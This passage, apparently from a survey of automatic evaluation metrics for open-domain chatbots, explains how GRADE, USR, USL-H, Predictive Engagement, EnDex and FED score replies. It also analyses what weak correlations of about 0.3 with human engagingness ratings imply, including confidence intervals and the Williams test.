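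Mehri and Eskenazi used part of this reasoning to defend their USR metric as a measure of how interesting a reply is. Generic replies appear in both the real and the random examples, so they should score around 0.5, below replies that suit only one conversation. This argument holds for replies that fit any conversation, but many dull replies don't. *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Phy, Zhao and Aizawa, 2020) gives an example in which a shop assistant says that an item is out of stock and asks whether the customer could come back next week. BERT-RUBER gave 0.97 to "Yes. That would be fine." and 0.98 to a reply that asked which day would be best. People gave them 0.75 and 1.0. The bland reply scores well because it answers the assistant's question, and BERT-RUBER is trained only to judge whether a reply fits the conversation.

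In a similar example from Ghazarian and colleagues, the reply "OK. Anything else?" follows a message about reminding some people to go slowly at first so that they don't run into the railings. The relevance part of BERT-RUBER scored this reply 0.84, while people gave it 0.42 on the same scale.

Random replies are also too easy to reject. Most are about something else, so a network can do well by checking whether the topics match, without learning to rank two replies on the right topic. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2021) object in *Towards Quantifiable Dialogue Coherence Evaluation* that metrics trained on coherent and incoherent examples give extreme scores, whereas people use several levels. Extreme scores wouldn't affect Spearman's coefficient if the order were right, but this training does little to teach the network to order replies of middling quality. Their metric learns from three levels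 of reply (random, deliberately misleading and good) and then from 270 replies that people had rated.

### GRADE's topic graph

GRADE is a coherence metric, and Huang and colleagues designed it to follow how a conversation moves from topic to topic. It works in two branches:

1. BERT turns the conversation and the reply together into one vector.
2. A keyword extractor picks out the topic words. For the crowd reply these might be "marathon" and "legs" from the user's message, and "crowds", "finish" and "pain" from the reply.
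3. GRADE looks up each keyword in ConceptNet, a public network of everyday concepts and the links between them, and adds information from neighbouring concepts up to two links away.
4. It connects every keyword in the conversation to every keyword in the reply, with a weight of 1 divided by the number of links between them in ConceptNet. If "marathon" were two links from "finish" and five from "egg", the weights would be 0.5 and 0.2.
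5. A second neural network condenses this graph into a vector, and a final set of layers turns both vectors into a score between 0 and 1.

GRADE uses RUBER's loss with a margin of 0.1, but Huang and colleagues chose false replies that resembled the real one instead of random ones. They used a search engine to retrieve similar replies and took the one in the middle of the list. They also drew 1,000 utterances at random, found the five closest in meaning to the real reply and picked one of those. To tell these false replies from the real one, the network has to learn more than the general topic.

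In tests on DailyDialog, the choice of false replies for training mattered more than the graph. The average correlation with coherence ratings was 0.281 for the full metric, 0.254 without the graph and 0.215 with random false replies. Each average covers five training runs because results varied between runs. Nearly all of the drop with random false replies came from one of the two chatbots tested, which wrote its own replies instead of picking them from a list.

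GRADE assumes that coherent replies stay close to the conversation's topics. It has trouble with replies that contain no topic words, such as "Not yet", because half of the graph is empty. It can also overrate a reply that is on topic but doesn't fit that point in the conversation. Huang and colleagues give an example of a reply that answers the line before last instead of the latest one. People rated it low, but GRADE and BERT-RUBER rated it high. In the marathon example, "Good luck on Sunday! Don't start too fast" would probably get a high score even though the race is over.

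### USR and USL-H: several scores in one

Later developers responded to the limits of a single score by training a separate model for each quality. USR has three such models. One is a version of the language model RoBERTa that Mehri and Eskenazi trained further on the conversations under study. It hides each word of the reply in turn, estimates its probability from the words around it, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The sum is meant to capture how natural the reply is, but because it is not averaged over the words, it also depends on the reply's length.

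The other two models estimate the probability that a reply is real rather than random. One receives the conversation and the fact or persona given to the speaker, and the other receives only the fact. Mehri and Eskenazi use these scores to judge whether a reply fits the context, is interesting and uses the supplied fact. A regression then combines the parts into one overall score, as a weighted sum.

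Mehri and Eskenazi describe USR as unsupervised, and its three models do train without human ratings. However, the weights in the final sum come from a regression on ratings they collected for the study, so the combined score is not fully unsupervised. With only five weights, the ratings probably help only a little. On PersonaChat, four of the five inputs to the sum are the same real-or-random score, and that score alone did slightly better than the full metric. Mehri and Eskenazi warn that USR may not work for chatbots that pick replies from a list, especially if the chatbot resembles USR's own models.

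USL-H stands for understandability, sensibleness and likability in hierarchy. Phy and colleagues built it from three BERT models:

- The understandability model learns to tell normal utterances from damaged ones, in which the developers shuffled, deleted or repeated words.
- The sensibleness model learns to tell the real next line from a random one.
- The likability model, in the version they tested most, measures how unusual the words of the reply are, on the assumption that a reply with at least one uncommon word is specific.

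The three scores combine as

score = α₁U + α₂S + α₃(S × L)

where the weights α add up to 1. The multiplication in the last term means that unusual words add little to a reply that makes no sense. The table shows the effect with equal weights and invented scores for three of the marathon replies.

| Reply | U | S | L | Simple average | USL-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
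| Legend | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Egg | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

A simple average can't separate the dull reply from the egg reply, but USL-H can. Phy and colleagues found the same pattern in human ratings of 250 replies. Detail raised a reply's overall rating if the reply made sense, but made no difference if it didn't.

The full metric had a Pearson correlation of 0.70 with the overall ratings, and the sensibleness model alone had 0.69. The part closest to engagingness therefore added very little, at least on everyday conversations with these raters. Phy and colleagues left engagement for future work.

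USR and USL-H are based on the assumption that a few measurable parts add up to quality, but each part can be scored wrongly. A model that estimates word probabilities can give a high score to a repetitive reply, since repeated words are easy to predict, and USL-H's understandability model is partly meant to catch such replies. USL-H's likability model can overrate a rare word in an otherwise empty remark, so "That is a veritable accomplishment" could score higher than "That is nice" without being more interesting.

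Yeh and colleagues found that BERT-RUBER, PONE, GRADE and USL-H give similar scores to the same replies. All four use BERT and were trained on DailyDialog, so agreement among them is weak evidence that any one of them is right.

### Learning engagement from ratings of whole conversations

Predictive Engagement tries to learn engagingness from human ratings. When Ghazarian and colleagues developed it, no public dataset had engagement ratings for single replies, so they used data from ConvAI, a contest in which people had rated whole conversations for engagement from 0 to 5. They copied each conversation's rating onto every reply in it, which gave 13,124 labelled pairs of message and reply. They then counted ratings of 2 or less as "not engaging" and the rest as "engaging", which made about 80% of the pairs "not engaging".

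Copying a conversation's rating to each of its replies is crude, because a good conversation can contain dull replies. To measure the mismatch, Ghazarian and colleagues had crowd workers rate 297 of the pairs individually. The copied ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.60 with the workers' ratings. When they averaged the workers' ratings over each conversation, the correlation with the conversation's rating was 0.85. Conversation ratings and reply ratings clearly have a lot in common, but many replies had a label that didn't suit them.

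The classifier uses BERT to produce a vector for each word, then takes either the average or the largest value across the words of the message and does the same for the reply. A small neural network turns the two results into a probability that the reply is engaging. The developers trained the classifier further on 300 pairs from DailyDialog, which workers had marked as engaging or not, to adapt it to everyday conversation.

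About half of those 300 replies came from people and were mostly engaging, while the rest came from a weak chatbot and were mostly not. A classifier can do well on such data by learning to tell human writing from a weak chatbot's, which may partly explain why the metric works on some collections and not on others.

Ghazarian and colleagues meant the engagement score to be used with other measures, and averaged it with the relevance score from BERT-RUBER. For "OK. Anything else?", relevance was 0.84 and engagement 0.14, and their average of 0.49 was close to the human score of 0.42. Without the relevance score, little stops the classifier from rating a lively but off-topic reply highly. The egg reply might score well, since it is fluent and asks a question, as people do in good conversations.

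### EnDex: learning engagement from Reddit reactions

EnDex replaces ratings with the reactions of Reddit users. Its developers processed about 5 million posts from 43 popular forums, removed toxic and non-conversational ones, and kept only posts that answered an earlier post (the parent), so that each example was a pair of message and reply. They then calculated an engagement score for each post from four signals:

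- Reply engagement is the number of replies the post received.
- Behavioural engagement is its upvotes minus its downvotes, or zero if Reddit had flagged the post as controversial.
- Attentional engagement uses the longest count of informative words in any reply and the number of edited replies.
- Emotional engagement is the probability, according to an emotion classifier, that the replies express positive emotions.

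Busy threads bring more replies and votes to every post in them, so *ENDEX* adjusts those two signals for popularity. A post's popularity value, PV, depends on its parent:

PV = 2 × (replies to the parent) + (upvotes of the parent)

The adjusted number of replies is then

adjusted = n + (M_PV / M_n) × (n / PV) × n

where n is the post's own number of replies, and M_PV and M_n are the median popularity value and the median number of replies in the dataset. The same formula applies to the votes. Suppose the marathon message was a Reddit post with 10 replies and 30 upvotes, so its PV is 50, and the legend reply received 3 replies of its own. With a median popularity of 20 (an invented figure) and a median of 1 reply, the adjusted number is 3 + 20 × (3/50) × 3 = 6.6. If the parent had been ten times as popular, the adjusted number would be only 3.36.

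Then comes a formula that limits the effect of very large numbers. The developers reasoned that a post with 100 replies is more engaging than a post with one, but not a hundred times more. They convert each signal x, apart from emotion, to

x / (x + α)

where α is the median of that signal: 1 for replies, 2 for votes and 18 for attention. A signal equal to its median becomes 0.5, and no signal can exceed 1. One reply gives 0.5 and a hundred replies give 0.99. Emotion is already a probability, so it needs no conversion.

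The final score is a weighted sum, with weights of 3 for replies, 3 for attention, 2 for emotion and 1 for votes. The published averages fit only if the developers also divided the sum by 9, the total weight, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. Suppose the legend reply also had 4 net upvotes, its wordiest answer contained 12 informative words and no edits, and its emotion score was 0.5.

| Signal | Raw value | After popularity | After x/(x + α) | Weight | Product |
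|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 3 | 6.6 | 0.87 | 3 | 2.61 |
| Attention | 12 | no adjustment | 0.40 | 3 | 1.20 |
| Emotion | 0.5 | no adjustment | 0.50 (unchanged) | 2 | 1.00 |
| Votes | 4 | 7.2 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.78 |

The products add up to 5.59, and dividing by 9 gives 0.62.

The developers use this score only to label posts for training. They label posts more than one standard deviation above the average as engaging and those more than one below it as non-engaging, and discard the rest. If the average were 0.48 and the standard deviation 0.15, the cutoffs would be 0.63 and 0.33, and the legend reply would just miss the engaging group. The final dataset has 40,162 posts of each kind. The engaging posts have an average score of 0.709, and the non-engaging posts 0.259.

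The developers used these labels to train RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of the model in USR, as a two-class classifier. The finished metric estimates which class a reply belongs to from the text of the message and reply alone. Discarding the middle makes the labels more reliable, but the classifier never trains on the moderately engaging replies it will later have to rank.

To test the four signals, the developers also trained a version on each one separately. Replies, attention and emotion worked better than votes, and the combination worked best. However, all the versions used the same non-engaging posts, which the developers had selected with the combined score. Even the "replies only" version therefore benefited from the other three signals, so the test can't show how well any signal works alone.

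EnDex relies on the assumption that whatever gets a reaction from forum readers would also hold the interest of one person in a conversation. But most people who react to a post are bystanders. Suppose a runner posts on Reddit about a long race and someone replies, "My sofa and I also went the distance on Sunday." The reply might get many upvotes and responses, and a classifier trained on such posts would probably rate it as engaging, but the runner might not find it worth answering.

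Reddit posts are written by people and are mostly readable, so the training data contain few examples of the broken text that weak chatbots produce. The developers made a second version whose non-engaging examples include garbled, copied and generic replies. This version did better than the first on four of their five test sets, with the largest gain on a set in which a chatbot had written half the replies.

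### FED: the probability of a complaint

FED, by Mehri and Eskenazi, uses the language model DialoGPT, which was trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit, and needs no further training. It is based on the idea that a listener's next remark reveals how good the reply was. FED uses a fixed list of possible remarks, called follow-ups, instead of real ones, and calculates the probability DialoGPT assigns to each follow-up after the reply.

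Each of FED's qualities has its own list. De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood*, print all the follow-ups. For engagingness the positive ones are "Tell me more!", "Wow! That's really cool!" and "I'm really interested in learning more about this." The negative ones are "Let's change the topic.", "I want to talk about something else." and "I don't really care. That's pretty boring." The score is

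Σ log P(positive follow-up) − Σ log P(negative follow-up)

This example uses one follow-up of each kind and invented values. After the legend reply, the log probability of "Tell me more!" might be −9 and that of the boredom complaint −12. The score is −9 − (−12) = 3, so "Tell me more!" is about 20 times as probable as the complaint, since e³ ≈ 20. After the dull reply, the values might be −13 and −12, for a score of −1.

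For most qualities of single replies, including engagingness, FED calculates these probabilities from the chatbot's last reply alone. It uses the whole conversation only for relevance, correctness and the conversation-level qualities. The engagingness score therefore can't depend on whether the reply fits the user's message, so "Octopuses have three hearts" would get the same score after a message about a marathon as after a message about the sea.

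De Bruyn and colleagues also report that FED calculates the probability of the conversation and the follow-up together, rather than of the follow-up alone, which favours long conversations and text that resembles Reddit. The formula suggests why length matters. Each follow-up's term includes the conversation's log-probability, which becomes more negative as the conversation gets longer. If a quality has equally many positive and negative follow-ups, these log-probabilities cancel out. If it has more negative ones, subtracting the extra terms raises the score, and raises it more for longer conversations. The engagingness list has three of each, so its score should escape this effect, but other qualities have unequal lists.

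Negative follow-ups work better than positive ones. Mehri and Eskenazi expected this, because people say "That's not relevant" but seldom praise someone for being relevant. De Bruyn and colleagues tested each follow-up separately against FED's human ratings of overall quality for single replies. The average Spearman correlation was 0.39 for the negative follow-ups and 0.24 for the positive ones. The correlation for "Wow! That's really cool!" was only 0.04.

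De Bruyn and colleagues also noticed that a follow-up written for one quality often correlated better with another. For example, a remark meant to measure engagingness might track correctness instead. A complaint of boredom may therefore indicate that something is wrong with a reply, but not that the reply is boring. For this reason, their own metric, FULL, measures only overall quality. It uses five complaints, including "You're really boring." They chose the five on the same dataset they then used to compare FULL with other metrics, which gave FULL an advantage.

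FED is based on the assumption that DialoGPT's predictions of what people say next reflect how they feel about a reply. A reply designed to prompt a particular reaction would therefore get a misleadingly high score. For example, "You won't believe what happened to me on Sunday" makes "Tell me more!" very likely, even though the reply ignores the user's sore legs. Mehri and Eskenazi themselves warn that developers could raise FED scores artificially by building chatbots whose replies invite particular follow-ups.

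### Their later use as baselines

These metrics remained in use as baselines against which new metrics were compared. In 2021 Ye and colleagues compared their coherence metric with BLEU, BERT-RUBER and GRADE, among others. The 2022 EnDex paper used USL-H, Predictive Engagement and the question and specificity rules. In the same year De Bruyn and colleagues included USR, USL-H, GRADE, Predictive Engagement and FED, but they copied the older metrics' results from the 2021 assessment by Yeh and colleagues instead of running the metrics again. Some baseline figures in later papers therefore repeat one set of measurements and reflect its choices, such as running Predictive Engagement without its relevance score. By 2025 the organisers of DSTC12 were using a prompted language model as their baseline.

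## Engagingness scores below 0.3 and what a correlation of that size means

The figure of 0.3 comes from one sentence in *ENDEX* (2022), which says that high scores on FED's engagingness ratings are hard to achieve and that none of the 12 metrics Yeh and colleagues tested passed a Spearman correlation of 0.3. The sentence covers only engagingness, a few hundred replies and the metrics available in 2021. Within those limits it is roughly right, but several published results on the same ratings are slightly above 0.3, and one is close to 0.5.

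### Checking the claim

Only the 12 reference-free metrics in Yeh and colleagues' 2021 assessment could run on FED. The paper shows their correlations with engagingness only in a chart. Its tables cover FED's ratings of overall quality instead, and those correlations are also low. Half of the 12 metrics are below 0.1, and only DynaEval, at 0.323, is above 0.3.

*ENDEX* comes close to checking the chart by rerunning two of the 12 metrics with Yeh and colleagues' public code, which had to be altered because a piece of supporting software no longer worked. USL-H, which the paper names as the best metric on FED's engagingness ratings in the 2021 assessment, scored 0.277, in line with the claim. Predictive Engagement scored 0.340, so the paper's own results table contradicts the claim. The altered code or the choice of replies may explain the discrepancy. *ENDEX* uses 261 of FED's 372 rated replies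 and gives no reason for leaving out the rest.

The FED metric is a borderline case. In 2020, a year before Yeh and colleagues' assessment, Mehri and Eskenazi reported a correlation of 0.318 for engagingness with the best of four versions of DialoGPT. The other three gave 0.268, 0.278 and 0.285. Mehri and Eskenazi had also adjusted the follow-ups slightly on ten conversations from the same dataset. On overall quality, Yeh and colleagues got 0.095 for FED, which is close to the 0.092 and 0.094 that Mehri and Eskenazi reported for two of the weaker versions and less than half the 0.209 of the best one. If Yeh and colleagues used one of those two weaker versions, its engagingness correlation would have been about 0.28, just under 0.3.

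The correlation also depends on how the question to raters is worded. On the same replies, the FED metric had a correlation of 0.431 with ratings of whether a reply was interesting.

The table also includes engagingness results on FED from two other papers. *DynaEval* (2021) introduced the DynaEval metric, which links a conversation's utterances in a graph and learns to tell real conversations from damaged ones. *GPTScore* (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 language models on random subsets of the data to save money.

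| Metric | Spearman correlation with FED's engagingness ratings | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 0.496 | *GPTScore* |
| Predictive Engagement | 0.340 | *ENDEX* |
| Question rule | 0.320 | *ENDEX* |
| FED, best of four versions | 0.318 | Mehri and Eskenazi |
| DynaEval | 0.300 | *GPTScore* |
| USL-H | 0.277 | *ENDEX* |
| DynaEval | 0.255 | *DynaEval* |
| FED | 0.240 | *GPTScore* |
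| EnDex, average of ten training runs | 0.225 | *ENDEX* |
| BERT-RUBER | 0.206 | *DynaEval* |
| USR | 0.107 | *DynaEval* |
| GPT-2 coherence score from HolisticEval | -0.086 | *DynaEval* |

FED has a higher correlation than DynaEval in one paper and a lower one in the other, which is a first sign that differences of this size are unreliable. GPT-3's correlation of 0.496 is well above the rest, but text-davinci-003, a newer GPT-3 model of the same size, reached only 0.355.

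Developers of newer engagement metrics don't always use engagingness ratings. Guo, Huang and Kong (2026), in *PMIScore*, define the engagement of a reply as

log( P(reply | conversation) / P(reply) )

The metric is the logarithm of how many times more common a reply is after a particular message than in general, so a generic reply scores about zero. A small neural network, trained on real and mismatched message-reply pairs, estimates this value. Guo and colleagues found that its scores agreed with human ratings better than several rival methods' scores. However, the human raters judged relevance, on 375 English pairs and 1,589 Chinese pairs, so these results can't show whether the metric's correlation with human ratings of engagingness exceeds 0.3.

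### EnDex's results on five datasets

EnDex's developers compared their metric with others on five sets of human ratings, of which FED is only one:

- BETTER has 297 replies from human conversations. Ghazarian and colleagues also had workers rate exactly 297 pairs from ConvAI, so this is probably the same set.
- PredEng-600 is Ghazarian and colleagues' set of 600 DailyDialog replies.
- FED has 261 replies in this comparison.
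- RED-TEST is EnDex's own set of 150 Reddit replies.
- GRADE has 150 replies with coherence ratings. The developers included it to see whether an engagingness metric also works for a related quality.

The table gives Spearman correlations. "Random" is a baseline that assigns scores by chance. "Retrained" metrics had further training on DailyDialog. EnDex+NS is the version trained on data that include garbled and generic replies.

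| Metric | BETTER | PredEng-600 | FED | RED-TEST | GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.025 | -0.013 | 0.081 | -0.053 | 0.045 |
| Question rule | 0.167 | 0.074 | 0.320 | 0.194 | 0.008 |
| Specificity rule | 0.357 | 0.102 | 0.254 | 0.122 | -0.090 |
| USL-H | 0.343 | 0.699 | 0.277 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| Predictive Engagement | 0.310 | -0.134 | 0.340 | 0.178 | -0.060 |
| Predictive Engagement, retrained | 0.368 | 0.450 | 0.195 | 0.258 | 0.173 |
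| EnDex, average of ten runs | 0.397 | 0.348 | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.248 |
| EnDex+NS, average of ten runs | 0.455 | 0.577 | 0.214 | 0.378 | 0.282 |
| Best single EnDex run | 0.511 | 0.629 | 0.253 | 0.405 | 0.352 |

The text of *ENDEX* ranks the question rule first on FED and EnDex a close second. That order holds only for the Pearson correlations, where the question rule has 0.320 and the best of the ten EnDex runs has 0.286. Choosing the best run after seeing the results gives EnDex an advantage over metrics that had only one run. By Spearman correlation, Predictive Engagement is first, the question rule second and the average EnDex run fifth, behind USL-H and a count of informative words.

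The Pearson and Spearman values for the two rules are identical to three decimals on FED, BETTER and RED-TEST. This would happen if both the ratings and the rules' scores had only two possible values, so the developers probably reduced them to yes or no before computing the correlations. If they also dropped replies with middling ratings, that would explain the 111 replies missing from FED. The correlations would then not be quite comparable with those from other papers.

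USL-H has the widest range, with 0.699 on PredEng-600 and 0.277 on FED, partly because the replies differ. On PredEng-600, a metric can do well by telling a weak chatbot's off-topic replies from sensible human ones. Yeh and colleagues found that on the same 600 replies, the correlation was 0.622 for GRADE, which measures coherence, 0.640 for USR, and 0.414 for Predictive Engagement, an engagement classifier. Since the coherence metric predicted the ratings better than the engagement classifier, the ratings probably depend mostly on whether the replies make sense. FED's replies come from two good chatbots and from people, and all three had average engagingness ratings between 2.49 and 2.75 out of 3, so there are few obvious failures to find.

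EnDex does best relative to the other metrics on BETTER and RED-TEST, but RED-TEST comes from the same source as its training data, which partly explains the result there. The baseline scores also need care. The EnDex paper reports -0.134 for Predictive Engagement on PredEng-600, while Yeh and colleagues report 0.414 for the same metric, and the retrained version scores 0.450. If a different version can change a result that much, the 0.340 on FED may also be unreliable.

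### How often a metric puts two replies in the right order

A correlation of 0.3 is easier to picture as a rate of correct decisions. Take two replies at random and ask which one people rated higher. A metric that guesses will be right half the time. Kendall's coefficient, τ, already counts such pairs, so if there are no ties

share of pairs in the right order = (1 + τ) / 2

There is no exact formula for turning Spearman's coefficient into Kendall's for all data. There is one if the ratings and metric scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that each is bell-shaped and a scatter plot of the two forms an oval cloud. Spearman's ρ then gives Pearson's r, which gives τ:

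r = 2 sin(πρ/6)

τ = (2/π) arcsin(r)

If the scores are bivariate normal, a Spearman correlation (ρ) of 0.3 corresponds to a Pearson correlation (r) of 2 sin(0.157) = 0.313 and a Kendall correlation (τ) of (2/π) × 0.318 = 0.203. The metric then puts about 60% of pairs (1.203/2) in the same order as the human ratings.

| Spearman | Pearson | Kendall | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 53% |
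| 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 86% |

A metric with a correlation of 0.3 puts 60 of every 100 pairs in the right order, compared with 50 for guessing. GPT-3's 0.496 on FED corresponds to about 67%, and USL-H's 0.699 on PredEng-600 to 75%. The 0.17 in the table is the average correlation between two of Lan and colleagues' volunteers when they rated the engagement of one chatbot's everyday replies. That corresponds to two people agreeing on the better reply only 56% of the time, so a low correlation for a metric doesn't by itself show that the metric is at fault.

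The 60% is an average over easy and hard pairs. Under the same model, a metric with a correlation of 0.3 ranks two replies correctly about 68% of the time when their human ratings are two standard deviations apart, and 76% when they are three apart. It performs worst on replies of similar quality, which developers often want to compare after a small change to a chatbot.

Real ratings don't follow the model exactly, so the percentages are approximate. They also apply only to pairs of replies that people rated differently, because a pair with equal ratings has no correct order. Many replies in FED have the same average engagingness rating because raters had only three options.

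Another common way to interpret a correlation is to square it. A Pearson's r of 0.3 gives 0.09, which people report as 9% of the variance explained. This is correct for predicting ratings with a straight line, but it understates how well the metric orders replies.

### Sampling error on a few hundred replies

FED's replies are a sample, and a different sample from the same chatbots would give a different correlation. The usual way to estimate how different is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale so that the error has about the same size everywhere:

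z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

The standard error of Fisher's z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of items. A correlation of 0.30 gives z = 0.310. With 500 items the standard error is 0.045, so a 95% interval for z, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from 0.222 to 0.397. Converted back to a correlation, the interval is 0.22 to 0.38. Spearman's coefficient needs an interval about 3% wider, which makes little difference here.

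Raters judged engagingness only for the single replies in FED, so the sample for engagingness is smaller than the 500 items that Yeh and colleagues list for the dataset. Their figure counts single replies and whole conversations together. (The 372 replies and 124 conversations make 496 items, and one more conversation with its three replies would bring the total to 500.)

| Number of items | Where the number comes from | 95% interval around 0.30 |
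|---|---|---|
| 500 | All of FED's items, replies and conversations | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| 372 | FED's rated replies | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 261 | The replies in EnDex's comparison | 0.19 to 0.41 |
| 124 | FED's conversations, each counted once | 0.13 to 0.45 |

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but three replies from the same conversation have the same speakers and often the same topic. The last row therefore uses a sample size of 124, which would be the effective size if the three replies in each conversation gave no more information than one. The true interval lies between the second row and the last.

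Most of the FED results quoted above, from BERT-RUBER's 0.206 to Predictive Engagement's 0.340, lie inside the interval for 372 replies. The fact that no metric passed 0.3 is therefore weak evidence that none of the 12 has a true correlation above 0.3, though it is better evidence that none has a true correlation of 0.6. The random baseline's scores had nothing to do with the replies, yet by chance they correlated with the ratings at 0.081.

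Picking the top metric from a long list biases its result upward. The highest of 12 noisy results is more likely to be too high than too low, so it will usually fall when someone repeats the test on new replies.

### Testing one metric against another

Papers on metrics usually report p-values that test a correlation against zero, and a weak correlation can pass this test. With 372 replies, a correlation of 0.10 is significant at the 0.05 level, but a metric with that correlation orders only about 53% of pairs of replies the way human judges do.

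To show that one metric is better than another, researchers need a test of the difference. Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap isn't good enough, because both metrics scored the same replies and their errors are related. If a sample happens to include many replies with odd ratings, both correlations fall together. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, recommends the Williams test, which takes this into account. Let a and b be the correlations of the two metrics with the human ratings, and c the correlation of the metrics with each other. Then

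t = (a − b) × √( (n − 1)(1 + c) / ( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (a + b)²(1 − c)³/4 ) )

K = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc

With a few hundred items, a t above about 1.97 or below −1.97 is significant at the 0.05 level.

On FED, Predictive Engagement has 0.340 and the average EnDex run has 0.225, with 261 replies. EnDex's developers don't report how strongly the two metrics correlate with each other, and the result depends on it:

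| Correlation between the two metrics | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.56 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 3.11 | 0.002 |

Whether a gap of 0.115 is significant depends on how closely the two metrics agree with each other. If they give similar scores to most replies, a gap between their correlations with human ratings is less likely to arise by chance. The gap between the question rule (0.320) and USL-H (0.277) is smaller, and it would be significant only if the two metrics correlated with each other above 0.9. That is very unlikely for a yes-or-no rule and a combination of three neural networks, so we can't tell from the FED data which is better.

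Steiger's test (1980) is an alternative to the Williams test. It applies Fisher's transformation to both correlations and divides the difference between the transformed values by a standard error that allows for the correlations' overlap. In the middle case of the table it gives 1.95, almost the same as the Williams statistic.

Both tests are meant for Pearson correlations and are only approximate for Spearman correlations. Wei gives the availability of a proper test as one reason to prefer Pearson. The alternative is the bootstrap, which *GPTScore* describes for comparing prompts. It draws thousands of random samples from the existing items, with repeats allowed, and recalculates both correlations for each sample. If metric A beats metric B in nearly every sample, the difference is probably real. On FED it would be best to draw whole conversations, so that related replies stay together.

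None of these methods accounts for variation between training runs. The ten EnDex runs on FED had a standard deviation of up to 0.05, so a single run can differ from the average by as much as some metrics in the table differ from each other.

Testing whether one metric is significantly better than another can leave a contest with many winners. In the 2017 contest for machine-translation metrics, the organisers counted a metric as a winner if no other metric was significantly better, and nine metrics won for Chinese-to-English translation. The same rule would probably produce many winners on FED's engagingness ratings too.

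### Filtering single replies and averaging many

A developer might use a metric to catch bad replies before users see them by blocking the tenth with the lowest scores. Under the same bivariate normal model, if the metric's Spearman correlation with human ratings is 0.3, people would put about 22% of the blocked replies in the worst tenth. With random blocking, the figure would be 10%. The filter would also miss 78% of the replies that people put in the worst tenth. At a correlation of 0.7, people would put 48% of the blocked replies in the worst tenth, so about half would still be blocked by mistake.

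A metric with a weak correlation is more reliable for comparing average scores than for comparing single replies. Suppose one chatbot's replies are better than another's by 0.2 of a standard deviation on average. The table shows how often the better chatbot would get the higher average score if the metric's errors were pure noise.

| Replies from each chatbot | Metric at 0.3 | Perfect metric |
|---|---|---|
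| 1 | 52% | 56% |
| 100 | 67% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 92% | More than 99% |

The weak metric needs about ten times as many replies as the perfect one to be right equally often. The exact factor is 1/r², which is 10.2 for r = 0.313. Scoring a thousand replies automatically takes very little compute, so using the weak metric on more replies is often worthwhile.

According to Wei, the machine translation metric BLEU has a correlation with human ratings above 0.9 when it ranks whole systems that translate into English, and below 0.5 when it ranks single sentences. Dialogue metrics can show a similar gap. On the DSTC9 conversations, the FlowScore metric had a Spearman correlation of 0.14 with the ratings of single conversations and 0.90 with the chatbots' average ratings.

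Averaging removes errors that vary randomly from reply to reply, but not errors that consistently favour one chatbot. In the example above, the better chatbot's expected lead in the metric's scores is 0.313 × 0.2, or 0.063 of a standard deviation. If the metric scores the other chatbot 0.07 of a standard deviation higher because of its style, for example because it asks more questions, the wrong chatbot will come out ahead, and more replies will only make that result look more certain.

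In Yeh and colleagues' tables, BERTScore had the highest Spearman correlation with the ratings of single replies in DSTC6 (0.337), but its correlation with the ranking of the systems was only 0.265, not significantly different from zero. GRADE's correlations were 0.122 for replies and 0.611 for systems. On DSTC9, GRADE's correlation went from -0.07 for conversations to -0.48 for chatbots. With so few chatbots, that last result could be chance, but it shows that averaging can strengthen a negative correlation as well as a positive one. All of these ratings are for relevance or overall quality, and there is no comparable test for engagingness on as many chatbots.

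### Are small correlations useful anyway?

A metric with a correlation of 0.3 can still be somewhat useful, because many small improvements add up. Suppose a chatbot writes ten candidate replies to each message and sends the one with the highest metric score. With a perfect metric, the chosen reply would be 1.54 standard deviations better than average. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be 0.48 standard deviations better, about a third as much. Users would probably notice an improvement of that size over a whole conversation, although the chosen reply would often not be the best of the ten.

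This calculation assumes that the correlation on the test replies also holds for the replies the metric has to choose between. However, *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation* (2023) reports a test of the FED metric on conversations with Athena, a spoken chatbot, in which FED's scores for interesting, engaging and specific were significantly lower for the replies people preferred than for the others. Choosing Athena's replies by these scores would have made the chatbot worse.

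The question rule shows another way the benefit can disappear. Its correlation of 0.320 on FED comes from conversations in which some replies ask a question and others don't. If a developer uses it to choose among ten candidates, nearly every reply will contain a question, and the chatbot will keep questioning the user without saying anything about itself. The correlation described the original mix of replies, which the developer has changed. This would be less of a problem with a metric that measures engagingness more directly, but any metric at 0.3 can still give many replies high scores for the wrong reasons, and choosing the top-scoring reply from many candidates tends to select those replies.

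## Language models as judges of conversation

An LLM judge scores dialogue, as USR and GRADE do, but a developer sets it up by writing instructions for a general-purpose language model instead of training a scoring model. The developer can measure a different quality by rewriting a sentence of the instructions. Developers need human ratings only to check the judge. Correlations published in 2025 and 2026 between judges' scores and human ratings range from below zero to about 0.9.

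### From a prompt to a score

Most judges start from a rubric prompt, which lists what to rate and on what scale. For the DSTC12 baseline, Mendonça and colleagues wrote a prompt that describes the model as an impartial evaluator and includes a one-line question for each of the ten qualities, such as "Are all chatbot responses relevant given prior context?" for relevance. The model must score each quality from 1 to 5, judging the chatbot's messages and not the user's.

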